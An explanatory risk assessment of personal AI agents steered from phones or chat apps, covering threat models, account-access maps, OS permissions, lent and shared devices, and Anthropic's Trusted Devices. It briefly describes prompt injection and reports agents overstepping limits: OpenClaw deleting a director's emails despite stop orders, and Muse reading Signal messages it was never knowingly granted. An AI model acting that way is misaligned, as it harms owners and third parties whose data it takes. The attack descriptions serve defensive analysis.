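# Risk assessment of personal AI agents with access to a user's devices, accounts and work systems

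## What a remote-controlled personal agent is and what can go wrong

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, its owner, through tools such as a web browser, files, apps and online accounts. It can send an email, for example, whereas a chatbot only drafts one for the person to send. The agent is remote-controlled when its owner gives it orders from one device, the steering device, while the work happens on another, the host. The steering device can be a phone, tablet or browser, and the host can be a computer or cloud server.

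These products reached a wide public in about a year. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install themselves, came out in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began letting users give orders by phone to its office agent, Claude Cowork (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). Meta's agent, Muse, launched in September and had more than 10 million downloads by November, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet also came out that autumn.

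### From an order to its effect

TechFinitive's *How to remote control ChatGPT Codex from your phone* describes a small test carried out shortly before the 2026 football World Cup. A journalist linked a phone to Codex, an OpenAI agent that writes code and handles files, and asked it from the phone to describe any very large files in the Downloads folder. Codex looked in the computer's folder, since the phone was only a remote control. Asked next about files of concern, it found an image of a driving licence and some bank statements. The journalist then told Codex to put "SENS" in front of the name of every sensitive file and tapped one permission prompt. Codex renamed the files without anyone touching the computer.

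An order like this one starts on the steering device, which contributes little beyond some text and a signed-in account. It then goes to a relay, usually the provider's own servers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a feature called Remote Control that works this way. The session on the owner's computer checks Anthropic's servers for work and receives the phone's messages from them over an encrypted connection. It opens no port to incoming connections. Dispatch, the phone feature of Cowork, works similarly. According to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, the message passes through Anthropic's servers to a component on the desktop, which starts a session to do the job.

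On the host, the model's output becomes tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command, which act on an app or an account. According to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), Claude first tries connectors, which let it use outside services such as mail or a calendar through an authorised interface. Where no connector exists, it can operate the browser, mouse, keyboard and screen directly. These actions can also have effects outside the account, such as when a client reads an email or a shop charges the card. The owner can change a renamed file back, but can't take back an email once a client has read it.

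The main weakness of this design is that each link in the chain acts on whatever the previous one passes along. The host receives an order from a signed-in account and, without a further check, cannot verify who typed it. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warns that, with Dispatch, one manipulated instruction or phishing link could cascade into actions that are hard or impossible to undo. It advises owners to connect phone and desktop only if they are comfortable with everything the agents could do, which may be much more than the owners intend.

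### Four arrangements

The chain looks much the same across products, but the host's location varies. That location determines what has to stay switched on and who holds the data.

| Arrangement | Where the work runs | What must stay on | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local session steered from a phone (Claude Code Remote Control) | The owner's computer | The computer and the Claude Code process | Files stay on the computer; Anthropic stores the session transcript |
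| Desktop agent sent tasks by phone (Dispatch) | The owner's computer | The computer, awake, with the desktop app open | Files stay on the computer; messages pass through Anthropic's servers |
| Cloud agent that reaches back to the computer (Cowork since October 2026) | Anthropic's servers | Nothing for cloud work; the desktop app for local files, browser and screen | Anthropic holds sessions, saved files and copies of the local files a task needed |
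| Self-hosted agent commanded by chat (OpenClaw) | The owner's computer or a rented server | The machine that runs the agent | The owner's machine holds the history; the messaging service and the model's provider handle the text |

With Remote Control, a session started on the owner's computer keeps running there while the owner views and steers it from a phone or browser. All the session's files and tools remain available remotely. Local execution does not make the session private, because Anthropic stores the owner's messages, Claude's replies and the tool activity on its servers while the connection is live. Text from a file that Claude opened may well end up there too. A setting that limits steering to verified devices is off by default.

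Dispatch also works on the owner's computer, but it shows the owner less. Claude starts the sessions a task needs and reports the outcome, such as a finished spreadsheet. The owner has to open a session to see every step. Anthropic is phasing out the feature, which is closed to new users and remains in a limited beta for some existing ones.

When Cowork launched in January 2026, it ran on the owner's computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Many descriptions of it still reflect that setup. Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra subscriptions run on Anthropic's servers, and the owner can't switch back, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Tasks that began on a computer before that date stay there until they finish. An owner who wants new work to run on their own computer has to use Claude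 Code instead.

A cloud session can still reach the owner's computer if the desktop app is open, but Claude can use only the folders that the owner has connected. The session can access local files only if it started on the desktop or is a scheduled task. When a task needs a file, Anthropic's system copies only that file to the cloud and deletes the copy when the owner deletes the session.

The newer consumer agents are of the same kind. Anthropic's Claude Duet has its own cloud computer and browser, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. Each of OpenAI's Dots does too, and its computer is separate from the owner's device unless the owner connects the two, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*.

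An OpenClaw owner runs a program called a gateway, which receives instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal and passes them to the agent. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* explains that the gateway can run on the owner's hardware or on a rented cloud machine, and that it forwards instructions to an outside model such as Claude. So even a self-hosted agent usually sends its owner's text to someone else's servers.

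Self-hosting also makes the owner responsible for most of the security. Everyone who can message an OpenClaw agent that has tools shares that agent's authority, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. In the default set-up for a single operator, the agent runs commands on the host without asking for approval. OpenClaw's developers consider this a deliberate convenience, not a vulnerability. That choice is defensible for one careful person on a spare machine, but it looks much worse on a family laptop.

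It's hard to call any of the four the safest in general. A cloud session can use less of the owner's computer than a local one, but it gathers the owner's material in a place the owner doesn't control. In September 2026 an outside researcher found a flaw in Muse that could have let an attacker into a user's dedicated cloud machine, with its emails and files, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Closing the laptop is a crude way to stop a local agent, but it doesn't stop a cloud agent, which keeps running scheduled tasks while nobody is watching.

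### Read tools, write tools and the limits of isolation

An agent's tools determine what it can affect. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* distinguishes read tools from write tools. Read tools bring in content, for example by opening an inbox or taking a screenshot. Write tools change something, for example by creating a calendar invitation, deleting a file, running a command or clicking on the screen. Anthropic considers write tools riskier because they can lead to actions that nobody wanted.

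That seems right for damage but is less clear for privacy, because an agent can do harm just by reading. Muse reminded one Meta employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had never knowingly connected. A colleague traced the reminder to a default permission to read notifications on Android phones. The Straits Times reported that Reuters reproduced the access with help from staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. Meta called such cases isolated incidents and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

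Mouse control makes the two groups even harder to tell apart, since the same click can open a page or confirm a purchase. It also bypasses some of the limits on which apps Claude can use. Claude asks before using each application, but a link it clicks in a permitted app will open even if that launches an app the owner never approved.

Running an agent's code in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no free access to the machine or network around it, helps protect the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, code in a Cowork cloud session can't reach the owner's home or company network, and the system destroys the sandbox when the session ends. Connector tokens, the strings that give their holder access to a service such as Gmail, never enter the sandbox, so someone who broke into it would not find them there.

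But the agent can use an account without holding the token. It sends a request to Anthropic's server, which uses the token to make the call. If the owner has granted permission to send mail, the agent can send it from a sandbox in a data centre just as it could from a laptop. Isolation protects the computer and its network from the code that the agent runs, but it doesn't protect the owner's mailbox or bank account, which are outside the sandbox. In all four arrangements, what else the agent can affect depends on the tools and accounts that the owner has connected.

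### Threat models and risk

A threat model describes what needs protection, from whom, and by which routes harm could come. One owner might want to protect a folder of tax records, and a mailbox that can be used to reset every other password, from a flatmate who knows the phone's PIN and from strangers who send email. The routes are then the phone and the inbox. Another owner of the same app would have a different threat model if they lived alone but kept clients' contracts in the connected folder.

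*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its threat model on who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. It lists three aims: redirecting the agent to the attacker's task, extracting data, and destructive acts such as deleting files. The scheme works well for attacks but does not cover an agent that deletes the wrong folder on its own, so a threat model for a personal agent also has to include harm without an attacker.

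Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its consequence, most simply by multiplying them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a one-in-ten chance each year of muddling a folder, which would cost its owner £50 worth of time. Suppose it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of paying £20,000 to a fraudster. The expected losses are £5 and £20 a year, so the rarer event carries four times the risk. This is only a rough guide. If losing £20,000 would ruin the owner, they have good reason to give that loss more weight than the multiplication does.

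Anthropic attributes the impact of a failure almost entirely to what Claude can read and what it is allowed to do, both of which largely depend on settings. The likelihood of a failure depends much more on the owner's life, including who picks up the phone and how much mail arrives from strangers, and product pages can't provide that information.

### Four sources of harm

Anyone who gets hold of the controls can cause harm. This could be a thief with an unlocked phone, or equally a child, partner or colleague who borrows it for a minute. They need no technical skill, because the agent will carry out a plain request. OpenClaw's developers describe most failures of their system as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

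A thief who steals a credential, meaning something that proves identity, such as a password, login cookie or access token, often doesn't need the owner's phone. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. Krebs on Security reported that a misconfigured page would give a visitor every credential the agent used.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads while doing a task for its owner. The agent may then follow those instructions, for instance by transferring money. The attacker does not need direct access to the owner's devices or accounts.

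An agent can cause harm through its own error, without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her emails in bulk. She sent orders to stop from her phone, but they had no effect and she had to run to the computer, according to Krebs on Security.

One source of risk can lead to another. Someone who steals the right access token can start giving the agent orders, and a hidden instruction in a web page can make the agent reveal a password. Identifying where an incident began is still useful because the remedies differ. For example, a screen lock stops a flatmate from snooping but doesn't protect against an email containing malicious instructions.

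## What the agent can reach on devices and in accounts

An agent's reach is everything it can read or change, either directly or by using one account, device or app to get into another. A mailbox receives password-reset links, a phone receives login codes, and a browser gives access to every site whose password it has saved. The list of connected apps in the agent's settings, which an owner will probably check to see what the agent can reach, is therefore usually too short.

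### Drawing the map

*User account access graphs* (2019) introduced a security method for mapping how control of one device, app or account gives access to others, because the weak points in a person's set-up lie in these connections and checking each account separately misses them. Devices, apps and accounts are points on the map, and an arrow runs from X to Y when control of X is enough to get into Y. For example, a phone with a signed-in mail app has an arrow to the mailbox, and the mailbox has an arrow to every account that sends its reset links there.

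Some accounts require two things at once, such as a password and a code from the phone, so neither is enough alone. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) uses arrows of the same colour for things that are required together and different colours for alternatives. The owner can record the same information in a plain list of every way into each account and everything each way requires.

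To find the agent's reach, the assessor starts with what the owner gave the agent, then adds any account for which the agent now has everything that one of the ways in requires. Each new account may supply the missing requirement for another, so the assessor repeats this step until a pass through the list adds nothing. In symbols, the reach R is the smallest set that contains the starting points and also contains Y whenever some way into Y, written as a set W of requirements, is a subset of R.

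An account is therefore only as secure as its weakest login or recovery method. Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, score accounts on this basis. They rate a password low, a text-message code medium and a hardware security key high. A login that requires several of these gets the highest of their ratings, while one that accepts any of them gets the lowest. An account that needs both a password and a security key therefore scores high. If the owner adds recovery by email, which they rate low as a worst case, the account drops to low. An agent that already has access to that mailbox can use it to get into the account.

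### A mailbox, a shop and a bank

Suppose an owner connects an agent only to their mail, and the agent has its own web browser, as Claude Duet does.

| To get at | The agent needs |
|---|---|
| Shop account | The shop password, or a reset link from the mailbox |
| Card stored at the shop | The shop account |
| Text-message codes | The unlocked phone, or access to its notifications |
| Bank account | A code by text message, plus either the bank password or a reset link from the mailbox |

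On the first pass, the agent can get into the shop account through the mailbox by requesting a reset link, reading it in the inbox and choosing a new password. On the second pass, it can use the card stored in the shop account, at least for purchases at that shop. It still can't get into the bank account. The bank's reset link would also arrive in the mailbox, but the bank sends the code to the phone, which the agent can't see.

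Suppose the owner of an agent that can already read the mailbox now lets it read the phone's notifications, perhaps so that it can mention deliveries. Notifications show text messages, including the codes in them. The agent now has both things the bank requires and can get into the account, which neither permission would have allowed alone. An owner who considers each request separately could have a good reason to approve both and never notice that together they give access to the bank account.

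Making the mail connection read-only wouldn't prevent a password reset, because the agent only has to read the reset link. Read access to the mailbox can therefore let the agent make changes in the user's shop account. Removing the browser would help somewhat, but a stranger could still request the reset and would then only need the agent to pass on the link.

The invented bank is weaker than some real ones. One participant in the study by Hammann and colleagues had a bank that required both the phone and a PIN, and no device or account on that person's map contained the PIN. An agent could not get into such a bank just by reading notifications. But account recovery is often the easier way in. Jin, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *SMS Goes Nuclear*, examined 201 popular online services and found that a text-message code alone was enough to reset a password far more often than to sign in. They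 also found that accounts display details that other services accept as proof of identity. After login, 41% of the mobile accounts showed the user's national identity number. Services have changed their login methods since 2021, so an owner should check the current recovery page of each important account.

The map shows the most that could go wrong if the agent misunderstands a task or someone else gets control of it. It doesn't predict what the agent will do. An agent that could reset the shop password, for example, will normally have no reason to.

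### What people leave off

Hammann and colleagues drew such maps with 20 people aged 19 to 40, in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. Each map had between 30 and 59 points, and the real number was probably higher, since the interviewer didn't press for every account. For 14 of the 20 people, the point that gave access to the most others was a device, usually the phone. Eight people let their phone display text messages while locked. All 20 only partly understood their own set-up, and they underestimated how much their email and devices gave access to.

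The participants were few and young, and the interviews date from early 2020, so the exact figures may not apply to other people. The pattern is still a concern for anyone who installs an agent on their main computer or phone, because more access paths start there than anywhere else.

Connecting an agent to a spare mailbox may not protect the main one, because the agent might be able to use the spare to reset the main account's password. Three of the maps contained two mail accounts that served as recovery addresses for each other, so whoever got into one could get into both.

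An owner can also use the interview as a checklist. It covers the devices and how they unlock, where the passwords are, each mail account, and how each important account handles login and recovery. It also covers which sites accept a Google or Facebook login and which sessions stay open. An open session should be a separate point on the map because it may let someone read mail without letting them change the mail password. The map should also include work accounts if the owner uses them on the same device. A shop account that doesn't give access to other accounts can be added last, unless it has a saved payment card.

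### Permissions that cover every app

On a phone or computer, one setting can give an agent access to dozens more things at once. The operating system, such as Android or macOS, controls what an app may do on the rest of the device, and agents often ask for the broadest permissions it offers.

Accessibility access exists for tools that help people with disabilities, such as screen readers. On Android, according to *Not an A11y* (2026), it gives an app structured access to what other apps display and lets it interact with them. An agent can use it to read a message and press the reply button. Screen capture gives the agent images, from which software can extract text. Notification access lets the agent read the phone's notifications, which often include the sender and text of a message.

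File access can be just as broad. Apple describes the Mac's Full Disk Access permission as covering all files, including the data of apps such as Mail, Messages and Safari (reproduced in The Eclectic Light Company, *Last Week on My Mac*, 2025). In macOS 27.2, another switch, Device Control and Data Access, lets an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app (Hackett, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, 2026).

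These permissions undercut the choices that an owner makes app by app. If the owner declines to connect a chat app, an agent with accessibility or notification access can still read the text that the app displays. End-to-end encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects messages from outsiders in transit, and the app has to decrypt them to show them to the owner. On the map, such a permission has an arrow to nearly every app on the device, including apps that the owner installs later.

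What the agent can reach may also change while it is working. When an agent operates a phone, apps will request permission to use the contacts, location or files, and the agent may answer these requests itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) warns that an agent with poor judgment could silently collect unnecessary permissions over a long session.

### How Muse got at Signal messages

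Muse found a Signal message sent by a Meta employee's sister without using Connector, its tool for linking apps. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, published on 18 November 2026, describes tests that reproduced this access, in which testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems.

On an Android phone, Muse read the messages from push notifications, using a permission granted during its initial setup. On an Apple laptop, it read them by combining the accessibility and screenshot tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone. iTiger's *Is the Mac's Security Promise Broken?* explains that Apple designed the iPhone's system to keep apps out of each other's data, whereas the Mac has decades of automation features that many programs rely on. This suggests that the operating system, more than any limit in Muse itself, determined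 what the agent could read.

Because the testers asked for the messages, their results show that the routes existed but not how often Muse used them without being asked. The employee's reminder is evidence that it sometimes did so.

Meta's defence that users had granted the permissions seems right in a narrow sense, because Muse couldn't have done what it did without them. Google made a similar point about Android notifications. But the employee didn't recall being asked about the permission, which was apparently on by default. Someone who allows notifications during setup so they can start using the app hasn't clearly agreed to let it read their sister's messages.

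Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, also said that many of the reported mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or details the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. In one reported mix-up, an employee received two bank balances although he had never discussed banking with Muse. Reuters could not establish whether such details were invented or belonged to other people. But hallucination doesn't explain the Signal tests, in which Muse retrieved the text of messages.

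### What Signal and Apple changed

Signal responded on 20 November by blocking screenshots of its app by default on iPhones with iOS 27. On Android, the app turns on a similar protection when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. The protection is aimed mainly at the assistants that Apple and Google build into their systems, and users can switch it off.

Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), calls the app's screenshot block incomplete in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, writing that it doesn't stop an agent from finding content in the device's files. The block isn't available on the Mac. In a footnote quoted in TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*, she writes, "We cannot reliably block screenshots on macOS." The block also doesn't keep agents such as Muse from reading notifications, as Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots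 by default to stymie AI agents* points out.

So the block stops neither of the routes Reuters demonstrated. Muse used notifications on Android, and nothing stops the screenshots on the Mac. An Android owner can close the notification route by setting Signal to hide the sender's name and the text, according to GSMinfo's *ИИ-агент Meta прочитал переписку в Signal, к которой не имел доступа*, but this also makes the notifications less useful to the owner.

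Apple's change addresses the cause more directly. On 16 November it released a second test version of macOS 27.3, which splits Device Control and Data Access in two. Accessibility is now for assistive technology, while a new permission, System & App Protection Override, is for apps that control other apps. The owner can choose which apps an agent may control, such as Mail but not Messages, and can require it to ask every time. Full Disk Access now lets the owner choose folders.

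The update applies only to new requests, and existing permissions remain valid, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). An owner who gave Muse broad access in October would have to find the setting and withdraw that access. Reuters therefore overstated the change, at least for people who already use Muse, when it wrote that the update effectively closed the route on the Mac. The new system was also still in testing, with a public release expected in December, according to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*.

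Owners can still grant full access. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's list of what the full override allows, which includes "Monitor Everything You Do". Tsai also notes that an app without Full Disk Access can get some of the same data indirectly by controlling other apps. Granting narrower access also leaves a gap. An agent that may use Mail but not Messages can't read the owner's chats, but it can use the mailbox, which in the example was enough to reach the shop and the card.

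### The people on the other end

The sister in the Signal case never installed Muse, saw its permission screens or agreed to its terms. The same is true of everyone whose messages, photos or documents reach an agent's owner. Whittaker argues that capturing a chat endangers the privacy of everyone in it. Muse's terms hold the owner responsible for what the agent does, but that doesn't give the owner's contacts a say in whether it reads their messages.

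If the recipient of a Signal message has turned off the app's block, an assistant can read the conversation on the recipient's phone, whatever the sender's settings.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission got the social network X to stop training AI on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected about third parties, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*. Such information could include holiday photos that someone sends to a friend with a connected agent. The regulator's action concerned training, but an agent can expose a photo or message just by reading it and repeating it in the wrong place.

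A map of what the agent can reach should show whose information is at each point. The agent might need the same permission to open a mailbox full of shop receipts as to open a phone with a support group's chat, but opening the chat would expose mostly people other than the phone's owner.

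## Who can give the agent orders: lent, shared and unlocked devices

Anyone who can give the agent orders can use everything it has access to. Whoever is holding a device on which the owner has signed in can usually give it orders, because most apps don't check who is using them after the first sign-in.

### Why the app takes the holder for the owner

When someone signs in to an app, the service checks a password, and perhaps a code, then issues a credential that the app stores on the device and sends with every later request. The service checks the credential each time but may not have verified the user's identity for weeks. A screen lock adds a check on the user, but it doesn't help once the owner has unlocked the phone and handed it over.

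For most apps this is a sensible compromise, because few people would put up with typing a password before every message, and a borrower can do only limited things with what's on a phone. With an agent, the borrower can also order work on another machine. Anthropic describes Dispatch as a way to hand Claude tasks that use everything on the desktop, including things the phone can't open.

With Remote Control, the borrower opens the Claude app, taps Code, chooses one of the owner's sessions from a list and types a request. A green dot marks the sessions that are online. If Claude needs permission for a step, the prompt can appear on the same phone, where the borrower can answer it. Permission prompts therefore protect the owner from the agent's mistakes but not from someone else using the phone.

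The agent also removes two limits on ordinary snooping. Someone who looks through a phone by hand has to know where to look and has to stop when the owner comes back. A borrower can ask the agent to find anything about money, and the agent keeps working after the owner has the phone back. Dispatch accepts standing orders, such as a report every Friday, so a single message could keep producing results for weeks.

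A borrower's orders leave a record. Dispatch keeps all its messages in one thread that never resets, so an owner who scrolls up may find orders they didn't give. Remote Control shows the conversation in the computer's terminal window as it happens. But these records show only that the orders came from the owner's account, so the owner could find it hard to convince a bank or an employer that someone else typed them.

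### A phone lent for a minute

When an owner lends someone their unlocked phone to make a call or look at a photo, the borrower is usually a friend standing next to the owner, so elaborate misuse of the agent is unlikely. A quick look at the agent's recent messages is much more plausible, and with Dispatch those could include summaries of the owner's mail and files.

Some people look through others' phones without permission. *Snooping on Mobile Phones* (Marques et al., 2016) estimated how many had done so in the past year. Since few would admit this directly, the study used a list experiment with more than 1,000 people recruited online. One group saw a list of harmless activities and reported only how many they had done. Another group saw the same list with snooping added. If the averages had been 2.00 and 2.31, for example, the difference of 0.31 would suggest that 31% of the second group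 had snooped.

The estimate was 31%, which fell to about one in five adults after the data were weighted to match the US population. The method assumes that the extra item doesn't change how people count the others. The figure is the share of people who snoop, not the chance that a particular owner becomes a victim. It covers partners and relatives as well as friends who briefly borrow a phone.

Using someone's accounts is more serious than looking at their phone, and closer to what a borrower does with an agent. *Characterizing Social Insider Attacks on Facebook* (Usmani, Marques and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to people who had got into the Facebook account of someone they knew by using that person's device. Among 1,308 participants, it estimated that 24% had done this and that 21% knew it had been done to them. In a second study, 45 people wrote about such incidents, and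 the motives included fun, curiosity, jealousy and animosity.

Both studies predate personal agents, so they can't show how many snoopers would give an agent orders. But they suggest that owners shouldn't assume this kind of misuse is rare. Before lending a phone, an owner can lower the risk by locking it to a single app with Guided Access on an iPhone or app pinning on Android, and requiring a PIN to exit.

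### Family tablets, shared computers and children

Anyone in the house can pick up a family tablet without asking and use whichever accounts are open. If one parent signed in to an agent on it to plan a holiday, everyone in the house can give the agent orders, possibly for months.

*She'll Just Grab Any Device That's Closer* (Matthews and colleagues, 2016) examines how people in households share devices and accounts. It found that sharing was common, even of phones, which people think of as personal. It identified six kinds of sharing, including borrowing, mutual use and accidental sharing. Trust and convenience strongly influenced what people shared. An owner who trusts their family with a tablet probably isn't considering that the tablet can now control their home computer through the agent.

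A shared computer account is worse, because the other person already uses the host. A couple with one Windows or macOS login share its files, its browser sessions and any agent that runs there, and a password on the phone doesn't prevent this. Separate logins help a good deal if each person locks the screen or signs out. They also keep one person's downloads from running with the other's permissions, which matters for the Muse flaw described below.

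A child who knows the passcode because of a game can cause trouble without meaning to, by asking the agent for a toy or telling it to delete some old files to make room. Muse can make purchases and send emails, as Columbus reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (2026). A purchase confirmation may help if it requires the parent's face or a separate PIN, but not if it's only a button that the child can press.

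It seems best to keep the agent off any device the whole family uses. An owner who wants it there anyway could give it an account with no stored card and no access to the main mailbox, which limits what anyone using the device can do with it.

### Computers left awake and stolen phones

A computer that hosts an agent often stays on while its owner is away, and Dispatch offers a switch during setup that keeps it awake. A computer can stay awake with its screen locked, so it is worth checking the two settings separately. If the owner turns off the screen lock because it interrupts a task, anyone who walks past can use the agent and everything else on the computer.

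How much this matters depends on who else can get to the computer. If the owner lives alone, a burglar is more likely to steal the computer than to use it. In a student house or an open-plan office, someone could use it for a minute without attracting attention. Closing the app's window isn't always enough to prevent this, since Muse's Mac app keeps running with its window closed, according to Columbus.

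Someone who steals a phone can give the agent the same orders as someone who borrows it, but has more time and a stronger motive. If the phone is locked and the thief doesn't know the passcode, the agent is fairly safe. The danger is a thief who grabs the phone while the owner is using it, or who has watched the owner type the passcode. That thief could find bank statements on the owner's computer with a couple of short messages, as the journalist in the Codex test did.

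When a phone is stolen, the owner also loses the device on which they would notice the agent's activity. They need another way to cut the phone off, and have to set it up before the theft.

### A partner or relative who knows the passcode

A screen lock doesn't stop someone who knows how to open it. A partner may also have hours alone with the phone on many nights, and may know the owner well enough to guess a password or answer a recovery question. If the agent holds a record of the owner's plans, messages and spending, the partner can ask it for a summary.

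Freed and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, studied how abusive partners use technology. They held focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors. Many of the attacks required no technical skill. The researchers describe a "UI-bound adversary", meaning someone who has already got past the sign-in and does harm through the ordinary buttons and menus. Other abusers installed ready-made spying apps.

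A personal agent is convenient for such a person because it is already installed and has the permissions the owner gave it, whereas a spying app takes some effort to install and may leave an unfamiliar icon. Security software is also unlikely to flag an ordinary request in an ordinary app. The study doesn't measure how often abusers use agents this way, and because it recruited people with experience of abuse, it doesn't show how common such attacks are among couples in general.

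In some of the cases Freed and colleagues describe, the abuser owned the device or account that the victim used. The same could happen with an agent if the abusive partner pays for the subscription, sets up the computer and knows every password. The service would then treat the abuser as the owner, and its security features would protect the abuser's access.

*Privacy Threats in Intimate Relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) explains why many standard protections fail in such cases. The article is an analysis rather than a new survey, and it covers relationships between partners, parents and children, friends, and carers. People in these relationships often have access to each other's devices and know the answers to each other's security questions, and they may be able to pressure each other into giving access. A biometric check can't detect whether the owner is looking at the phone willingly.

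The remedy depends on the owner's relationship with the other person. If the owner is worried only about curiosity, a new passcode may be enough, along with a separate lock on the agent's app if the phone offers one. The owner should also check whether the phone accepts anyone else's face or fingerprint. An owner who fears a partner should get advice from a domestic violence service before cutting off access, because a sudden lockout can alert the partner and put the owner in more danger.

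### A chat that other people can post to

If an agent takes orders through a messaging app, as OpenClaw does, someone can give it orders without holding the owner's phone. Users can also message Muse through WhatsApp, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Claude Code's Channels feature forwards messages from Telegram, Discord or iMessage into a session, and Claude reacts to them while the owner is away.

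In a private chat, the agent's security depends on the security of the messaging account. If the owner leaves WhatsApp open in a browser at work, anyone who uses that computer may be able to give the agent orders. Adding a friend to a group chat that can message an OpenClaw agent with tools lets that friend use the owner's files and accounts through those tools. The group's administrator may not know that one of its members is an agent.

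An agent set to accept messages only from a fixed list of senders will ignore the rest of the group. The owner should test this by sending a harmless request, such as asking for the time, from an account that isn't on the list. Even with a correct list, anyone who picks up a listed person's unlocked phone can give the agent orders, because it checks only the account. Some owners have also left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet, which lets strangers in.

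### How Trusted Devices works

Anthropic's Trusted Devices feature addresses some of these cases. It requires a known device and a recent sign-in before anyone can view or steer a Remote Control session from Anthropic's website or apps. It also applies to Computer access in Cowork. The feature is in beta and off by default. People on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans can turn it on with the "Require trusted devices" setting. On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator turns it on for the whole organisation.

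The owner first enrols each phone, browser or desktop app they want to use. Anthropic offers enrolment only shortly after a full sign-in, so a device can't silently join the list just because it has an old session open. Each enrolled device receives its own credential. Anthropic stores the device's name, platform and enrolment time, along with a matching public key that lets it check the credential without holding a copy.

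After that, the owner can view and steer sessions without a prompt for 18 hours after the last sign-in. The next attempt to use Remote Control once that period ends triggers a step-up check, in which the owner proves their identity again with Face ID, Touch ID, Windows Hello or a passkey. A new 18-hour period then begins. The check runs on the device, and Anthropic doesn't receive the face or fingerprint data. Someone whose machine supports none of these methods can use a hardware security key or sign in again.

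The owner can remove a device in the account settings, which revokes its credential immediately. The device can enrol again only after a new sign-in. Credentials also expire if nobody renews them, so a forgotten tablet eventually drops off the list of enrolled devices.

Switching on the feature doesn't affect Remote Control sessions that are already running, which continue without the device requirement until they end. An owner who turns it on because their phone has just gone missing therefore has to end those sessions too. Removing the phone from the list of trusted devices wouldn't close them, because they never required a trusted device.

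### How far it helps in each case

The 18-hour limit leaves plenty of time to misuse a phone. If the owner confirms with their face at 7 a.m., the phone won't show another prompt before 1 a.m. Anyone who borrows it unlocked at lunch can control the computer just as the owner can.

| Case | What Trusted Devices does | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Phone lent for a minute | Nothing within the 18 hours | Locking the phone to one app before lending it |
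| Family tablet | Blocks remote steering if the owner never enrols the tablet | Keeping the agent off the tablet |
| Shared computer account | Nothing for someone using Claude Code in the computer's terminal | A separate login for each person |
| Host left awake | Nothing for someone sitting at an unlocked computer | A screen lock |
| Stolen, unlocked phone | Stops a thief who can't pass the next check; lets the owner remove the phone sooner | A way to remove the phone from another device |
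| Partner who knows the passcode | Little, if the passcode can replace the face or fingerprint | A new passcode and a review of enrolled devices, where that is safe |
| Child | Nothing on an enrolled phone within the 18 hours | A separate PIN for purchases |
| Shared chat channel | Doesn't check people who post through another company's app | A short list of permitted senders |

Depending on the device, a biometric check may not stop a partner who knows the PIN or screen-lock code. Windows Hello can work with a PIN, and many phones let people use a passkey with the screen-lock code when the face or fingerprint check fails. An owner can test this by deliberately failing the biometric check and seeing whether the phone then accepts the code.

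Enrolment has a similar weakness. It requires a full sign-in, but anyone who can complete one on the owner's account can enrol their own device. If the sign-in relies on an emailed link or code, an unlocked phone with a mail app may be all they need. The list of enrolled devices is therefore worth checking now and then, especially for a second phone of the same model.

Trusted Devices also covers only part of what a Claude account can do. Ordinary Claude chat still works on a device that isn't enrolled. If the owner has connected their mailbox to chat, someone who borrows such a device may be unable to control the owner's computer but could still ask Claude what is in the mail. Anthropic doesn't list Dispatch among the features that Trusted Devices covers, so the setting may not protect people who still use Dispatch.

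The feature is more useful against someone far away who has obtained an open Claude session but none of the owner's devices. That person can't steer a covered session without enrolling, which requires a full sign-in. It also helps an owner who signed in on a hotel computer and forgot to sign out. These are good reasons to turn it on, since it requires only about one face scan a day.

Stopping a borrower with an unlocked phone would require a check on each order, or at least on each sensitive one. That would irritate an owner who sends dozens of short messages in an afternoon, which is presumably why Anthropic chose a limit that interrupts people about once a day. This seems fair for someone who lives alone and rarely lends their phone, but someone in a crowded house would have reason to want a much shorter limit.

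### Dictated orders to Muse

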